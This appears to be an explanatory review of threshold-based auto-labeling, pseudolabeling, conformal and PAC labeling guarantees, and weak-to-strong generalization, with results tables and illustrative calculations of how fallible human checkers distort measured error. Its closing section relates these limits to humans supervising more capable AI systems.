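| Tolerance | Softmax error | Softmax coverage | Colander error | Colander coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 12.7% | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| 2.5% | 5.9% | 12.7% | 1.3% | 78.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 14.0% | 3.0% | 78.5% |
| 7.5% | 6.8% | 16.7% | 4.3% | 78.9% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 21.3% | 6.3% | 79.0% |

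At a 1% error tolerance, Colander slightly missed the target. Softmax missed it by far more, and its results were the same at 2.5%. With the fixed safety margin, a 2.5% tolerance allows a measured error of only about 0.6%, so probably only thresholds with no observed mistakes passed at either tolerance, as on Unit-Ball with 100 validation items. Even so, 5.9% of softmax's labels were wrong.

Colander's coverage hardly changes with the tolerance because the pool ran out of unlabeled pictures before people reached their limit of 10,000 training labels. The pool held 40,000 pictures, and coverage of 78.5% means the model labeled 31,400 of them, leaving at most 8,600 for people.

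When a run empties the pool, coverage is the share that people did not label. Raising the tolerance from 1% to 10% made the error five times as large and saved only about 260 human labels. It is unknown how much a strict tolerance would reduce coverage on a pool too big to finish. Running out of data could also hide differences between networks, since Colander's coverage was above 75% with all three. The pool also ran out on 20 Newsgroups, but not on Tiny-ImageNet, where nearly 27,000 pictures were left unlabeled.

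### The labels that coverage leaves out

Colander needs human labels for validation, as TBAL does with any score. The researchers also used a separate labeled set to choose λ and other settings, and a user would have to pay for those labels too. They ran the first round five times with each combination of settings and kept the combination with the highest coverage within the error tolerance. If none met the tolerance, they kept the one with the lowest error. The alternatives went through the same kind of search, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

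On CIFAR-10, Colander used about 8,600 human labels for training, 8,000 for validation and 2,000 for tuning, or 59 human labels per 100 machine labels. Softmax needed far more human labels for each machine label, since 20,000 human labels produced about 5,600 machine labels. A run took about an hour and a half with Colander or a calibration method, and about an hour with neither.

### From labeling a dataset to training a model

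Unlike TBAL, self-training adds machine labels to the training set. It is common in semi-supervised learning, where the goal is a good model and the machine labels are called pseudolabels. A model trained on its own wrong pseudolabels may repeat those mistakes with more confidence.

Liu and Liu found the same weakness in confidence scores for image segmentation, where a model labels every part of a picture. In *When Confidence Fails*, they report that the scores do not distinguish right from wrong predictions well, and that discarding low-scoring predictions throws away the hardest and most informative data. *A Confidence-Variance Theory for Pseudo-Label Selection in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes combining confidence with variance to separate reliable from unreliable predictions without a hand-set threshold.

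The Wisconsin group responded by adapting Colander. *Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called PabLO, which relearns the scores and thresholds at intervals during training. The group added PabLO to two existing methods, Fixmatch and Freematch. Fixmatch accepts a pseudolabel if its softmax score passes a fixed threshold, while Freematch adjusts the threshold for each class as training proceeds.

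The version of *Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL* submitted for review gives the following test accuracies, averaged over three runs with a 5% tolerance. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN contains images of digits from Google Street View.

| Dataset | Training labels | Labels for PabLO's scores and thresholds | Fixmatch | Fixmatch + PabLO | Freematch | Freematch + PabLO |
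|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 2,000 | 90.8% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 6,000 | 59.1% | 69.1% | 63.1% | 68.8% |
| SVHN | 250 | 6,000 | 97.6% | 96.5% | 92.9% | 96.7% |

The largest gain is 10 points, on CIFAR-100. Vishwakarma and colleagues write that accuracy improved in all settings, but their table shows that it fell by a point with Fixmatch on SVHN.

The third column matters more than the small gains on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, PabLO learned its scores and thresholds from 2,000 labeled pictures, eight times as many as the model had for training. The other methods could also use labeled validation items, but only to pick the best version of the model. The paper does not test Fixmatch and Freematch trained on those 2,000 pictures, which would be a stricter comparison. Fixmatch with PabLO reached 82.7% when it had only 500 labels for scores and thresholds,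 well below Fixmatch alone, and 91.7% when it had 1,000, slightly above Fixmatch alone.

The researchers made the comparison fair on computing time. PabLO slows each training step, nearly sixfold on SVHN, so they ran it for 25,000 steps and gave the other methods between 37,000 and 145,000. But Vishwakarma and colleagues said in their conference talk that existing methods can need around a million steps, so the results compare models early in training, and the gap could narrow later.

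The group also used PabLO to measure how much label errors hurt a model trained on them. On CIFAR-10, Fixmatch with PabLO reached 93.1% accuracy at a 1% error tolerance, 91.5% at 10%, 88.4% at 20% and 56.7% at 40%. Tightening the tolerance from 40% to 1% during training gave 91.1% accuracy, while loosening it from 1% to 40% gave 35.4%, so a model can apparently recover from bad pseudolabels early in training if better ones follow.

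In another test, the model kept its old pseudolabels for items it was no longer confident about. Accuracy with plain Fixmatch fell from about 90% to 68%, but with PabLO it stayed near 93%, which suggests that PabLO's pseudolabels were accurate enough to reuse.

In the talk, Vishwakarma and colleagues said the method's main limitation is its need for validation data, which could be a bottleneck in practice. They suggested using generative AI to make more validation items from a small initial set, or learning the scores from pseudolabels. Either approach would require fewer human labels, but some of the labels used to judge the model could then be wrong.

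## What do the results mean when the checkers are fallible?

Both Wisconsin papers assume that human labels are always right and that the validation items are a random sample from the same source as the pool. Neither works out what happens when these assumptions fail, so the calculations in the next two subsections are illustrations with invented numbers, not published results.

### When people make unrelated mistakes

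Suppose there are two classes, and the model is wrong on 2% of the items above the threshold. Human checkers are wrong on 5% of the same items, independently of the model. Every disagreement between the two is counted as a model error, whether the model is wrong and the checker right (0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%) or the model is right and the checker wrong (0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%). The measured error is therefore 6.8%, so with a 5% tolerance TBAL rejects these labels even though their true error is 2%.

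If e is the model's true error rate and c is the checkers', then

measured error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)c

Even a perfect model has a measured error of c. With a 5% tolerance and any safety margin, it would usually label nothing. More validation data would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the disagreement rate more precise.

As models improve, checkers' errors make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes. In the example, that share is 72%. If the model's error rate fell to 0.5%, the measured error would still be about 5.5%, and the checkers' share would rise to 91%.

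Someone who knows c can solve the formula for e, but a small mistake about c changes the result a lot. With a measured error of 6.8%, assuming that c is 4% gives a model error of 3.0%, while assuming 6% gives 0.9%. A safer remedy is to have three people label each validation item and take the majority label. If each person is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time and the measured error falls to 2.7%. This triples the cost of the validation labels.

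### When checker and model share mistakes

The model's errors are probably not independent of the checkers' errors, because the model learns from human labels. If the people who label the training data consistently call coyotes wolves, the model will learn to do the same. If they also label the validation data, those mistakes will count as correct.

Suppose the model mislabels 8 of every 100 items above the threshold, and the checkers give the same wrong label for 5 of those 8. The model and the checkers then disagree on only 3 items in 100, so the labels pass a 5% tolerance even though 8% are wrong. A majority vote among checkers who all make the same mistakes would not change this result.

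Without knowing how the machine's mistakes overlap with the checkers', a user can only say that the true error lies between |m − c| and m + c, where m is the measured error and c is the checkers' error rate. If m is 3% and c is 5%, the true error could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and a larger validation set would not narrow that range.

People who check a language model's labels can also come to share its mistakes. According to *DALL* (2026), a paper on labeling with language models, people increasingly check or correct a model's labels instead of writing their own, and relying on those labels too much can lead to automation bias. If a model is wrong on 10% of items and reviewers accept 60% of its mistakes, the measured error is 4%. Validation labels are safer if people write them without seeing the model's answer.

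### When the pool is different

Even with perfect human labels, the measured error can be misleading if the validation set doesn't resemble the pool. TBAL removes used validation items after each round so that the rest still resemble the pool, but this does not help if the two differed from the start. Suppose the model is less accurate on night photographs, even above its threshold, and the validation set consists mostly of daytime ones. The measured error will then be lower than the true error on a pool with many night photographs.

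Researchers who use language models to classify texts face the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes methods that correct a study's results for the model's mistakes. Some need no assumptions about how the model errs, but they require a properly drawn sample of correct labels. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) covers the case where the human labels also contain errors.

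### A guarantee for the whole dataset

Two newer guarantees are far tighter than the TBAL theorem. They bound different errors, though, and both still treat the human labels as correct.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, start with a model that is already trained. Experts label the items on which the model's uncertainty is above a cutoff, and the model labels the rest. The user chooses ε and α. With probability at least 1 − α, the finished dataset then satisfies

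(wrong labels) / (all items) ≤ ε

To find the cutoff, experts label a random sample of the dataset. For each possible cutoff, the sample gives an upper confidence bound on the share of the whole dataset that would get a wrong machine label. The chosen cutoff is the highest one for which this bound is acceptable.

Trying many cutoffs does not weaken the guarantee here. Accepting more machine labels can only add mistakes to the dataset, so the true error never falls as the cutoff rises. The method can therefore fail only if the bound is too low at the first cutoff where the true error exceeds ε, and the probability of that is at most α. This argument does not apply to TBAL, because the error among accepted labels can fall as well as rise.

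The guarantee is also weaker than TBAL's in an important way. If experts label 9,000 of 10,000 items correctly and the machine gets 500 of the other 1,000 wrong, the overall error is 5% but the auto-labeling error is 50%. As long as the experts are right,

overall error = coverage × auto-labeling error

A dataset that meets TBAL's tolerance therefore meets the same tolerance overall, but the reverse does not hold.

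Candès and colleagues tested the method 1,000 times on each of several datasets, with both ε and α set to 5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the texts, and the image network ResNet-152 labeled ImageNet. The last column shows the error that 95% of runs did not exceed.

| Task | Model's error on all items | Expert labels saved | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
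| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

The savings on text are modest because GPT-4o's stated confidence predicts its accuracy poorly. For comparison, Candès and colleagues also tried a rule that accepted GPT-4o's label whenever it reported less than 10% uncertainty. On political bias, this rule accepted 17.8% of the labels. The mistakes among them made up 2.95% of the dataset, well within a 5% overall tolerance, but about 17% of the accepted labels were wrong. On the other two text tasks, 16% and 14% of the accepted labels were wrong.

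Adding a second model raised the saving on political bias to 41.6%. A learned router chose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, with a newly learned uncertainty score. *HyPAC* (2026) also divides items among labelers of different cost and quality. It uses two thresholds and guarantees with high probability that the error rate stays below the user's tolerance.

The error guarantee does not cover the experts' mistakes, which add to the total error. In the political bias test with GPT-4o alone, experts labeled about 86% of the articles. If 5% of those labels were wrong, they would add about 4.3 percentage points of error.

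### A guarantee for the accepted labels

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, address the labels that the machine supplies. Their method, Conformal Labeling, bounds what they call the false labeling rate:

E[(wrong accepted labels) / (accepted labels)] ≤ α

E is the average over random draws of both the human-labeled calibration set and the pool, and the ratio counts as zero if the method accepts nothing. α is the error target, not a probability of failure. The guarantee assumes that calibration and pool items are independent draws from the same distribution and that the calibration labels are correct. It also assumes a fixed model, whereas TBAL retrains the model every round.

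Conformal Labeling estimates how many wrong labels will pass a cutoff from the model's mistakes on calibration items, whose correct labels are known. Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 calibration items wrong. In a pool of 10,000, about 2,000 of its labels should then be wrong. A cutoff that lets through 25 of the 200 known mistakes, or one in eight, should let through about 250 of the wrong labels in the pool. If 5,000 labels pass the cutoff, about 5% of them are wrong. The method uses the loosest cutoff at which this estimated error rate meets the target, with small corrections that make the guarantee hold for samples of any size.

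Huang and colleagues tested it with language models on medical exam questions (MedMCQA), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU) and hard competition mathematics (MATH-L5). Each result is an average over 1,000 runs.

| Task | Labeler | Target | Error on all items | Share accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 40.4% | 21.1% | 9.9% |
| MMLU | Qwen3-32B | 10% | 21.4% | 72.4% | 10.0% |
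| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 10% | 18.2% | 80.1% | 10.0% |
| MATH-L5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5% | 6.0% | 51.3% | 4.7% |

In the last row, the method rejected nearly half the labels to reduce the error by little more than a percentage point, because the uncertainty score hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. A better score can let the method accept more of the right answers. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same problems and a 2.5% error target, the method accepted 27% of the right answers using the usual score, and 95% using a score based on how often the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly.

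The bound applies to an average, so a single dataset can miss the target. On MMLU with Qwen3-32B and 1,000 calibration questions, the error exceeded 10% in 48% of runs, but was below 11.5% in nine runs out of ten. With only 10 calibration questions, nine runs out of ten had an error below 21.4%. Being confident about a particular dataset requires a high-probability guarantee, like that of Candès and colleagues, or a stricter target.

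Huang and colleagues also tested a mismatched pool by calibrating on ordinary ImageNet pictures and then labeling pictures with altered brightness. At the most severe level, the model's accuracy fell from 73% to 53%, but the error among accepted labels was 5.6%, just above the 5% target. The share of correct labels that were accepted fell from 72% to 54%, which suggests that the model became less confident as it became less accurate. This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about a model that stays confident as its accuracy falls, which is the danger in the day-and-night example.

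The guarantee does not hold across TBAL's rounds. When Huang and colleagues replaced Colander's threshold rule with their own in a TBAL run on MNIST, coverage rose from 83.7% to 94.3%, but the error rose from 3.5% to 5.6%, above the 5% target. They suggest that later rounds violate the assumption that draws are independent, and point out that keeping the average error within the target in each round does not ensure that the average error for all rounds combined stays within it.

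All of these language models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The closest test to one with a very strong labeler used programming problems on which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was 99.4% accurate. In runs where the calibration set contained no mistakes, the method had no errors to use in setting its threshold. With 100 calibration problems and a 1% error target, it accepted every remaining answer, and 1.6% of them were wrong. With fallible checkers, the calibration set would have contained apparent mistakes, but most of them would have been the checkers' own.

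### Learning from labels that are known to be imperfect

Another approach is to learn from labels even though some will be wrong. Snorkel AI's *Weak supervision for non-categorical applications + superalignment* (2024) explains *weak supervision*, which combines noisy labels from several cheap sources, such as people, other models and simple rules, into a better estimate of the right label. If three sources are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

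In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Shin, Cooper and Sala offer an explanation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). Some items contain an easy pattern that both models can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the strong model can use, and some contain both. The share of items with both patterns is called the *overlap density*.

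In an example for Snorkel AI, Shin describes a child who recognises cars by their wheels and an adult who can also use the body shape and windshield. The child labels complete cars correctly. The adult could learn what car bodies look like from many such labels, and then recognise a car without wheels, which the child would get wrong. The adult learns nothing new from pictures that show only wheels, and the child's labels for cars without wheels are too unreliable to learn from.

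The paper's Theorem 4.1 bounds the strong model's error on the items that have only the hard pattern. In simplified notation, it is

error ≤ D + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − A − R)

Here ε₂ is the weak model's error on those items, and D is how often the two models disagree on them. A is how often they disagree on overlap items that the weak model labeled correctly, and R is the share of those overlap items on which small changes to the input too easily change the strong model's answer. The constant c measures how closely the hard items are connected to the overlap items. If ε₂ is 50%, D is 40%, A and R are 5% each and c is 0.8, the strong model's error is at most 18%. The overlap density does not appear in the formula, but it determines how many useful examples the strong model has to learn from.

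In the main experiment, a small language model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, supplied labels for Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. Shin and colleagues classed an item as likely overlap if Qwen was confident about it but it resembled items Qwen was unsure about. They varied the share of overlap items in the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of items fixed. Three of the 19 datasets show the range of results.

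| Dataset | Items | Detected overlap | Training items | Result with more overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz (reasoning questions) | 833 | 42% | 347 | Too little overlap for an effective gain |
| DREAM (questions about dialogues) | 2,541 | 59% | 1,037 | Better, but still close to the weak model |
| Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | 5,000 | 77% | 1,150 | Close to training on true labels |

QuaRTz also had only a third as many training items as the others, which may explain part of its poor result. More seriously, the items without overlap include those on which the weak model is unsure, so raising the overlap share also removes wrong labels, which would help even if the theory were false. An experiment on artificial data is better evidence. Adding items with only the easy pattern, which the weak model labels well, did not improve the strong model on hard items. Adding items with only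 the hard pattern did not help either, because their labels were too noisy.

### Withholding labels or learning past them

TBAL sends people the items on which the model is unsure. Weak-to-strong training has nobody to label those items, so it relies on the strong model to become more accurate than the labels it learns from. The two approaches might be combined. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a classifier, P(IK), that estimates whether a strong model knows the answer to a question. The classifier was trained only on one set of science questions, but it worked to some degree on other subjects and difficulty levels. It might show where weak labels are unnecessary.

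Shin and colleagues present their work as relevant to *superalignment*, the problem of aligning AI systems with human values when those systems are far more capable than people. They use small language models as stand-ins for weak supervisors of superintelligent systems. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, likewise call the setting an analogy for how humans might guide superhuman AI. Shin argues in the blog post *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens* that few people will be able to supervise advanced AI, with mathematicians as the example, and that weak-to-strong generalization "may hold the key to achieving superintelligence".

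Vishwakarma and colleagues present TBAL as a way to build datasets. Applying the noisy-checker calculation to people who review an advanced AI's work is an inference, though a natural one, since reviewers who share the AI's mistakes would also underestimate its error rate. In the overlap experiments, Shin and colleagues had the true labels, which such reviewers might lack, so they could verify that the strong model had outperformed the weak one. People supervising a system on questions they cannot answer themselves would see only that its answers differed from theirs, and could not tell from that alone which were right.
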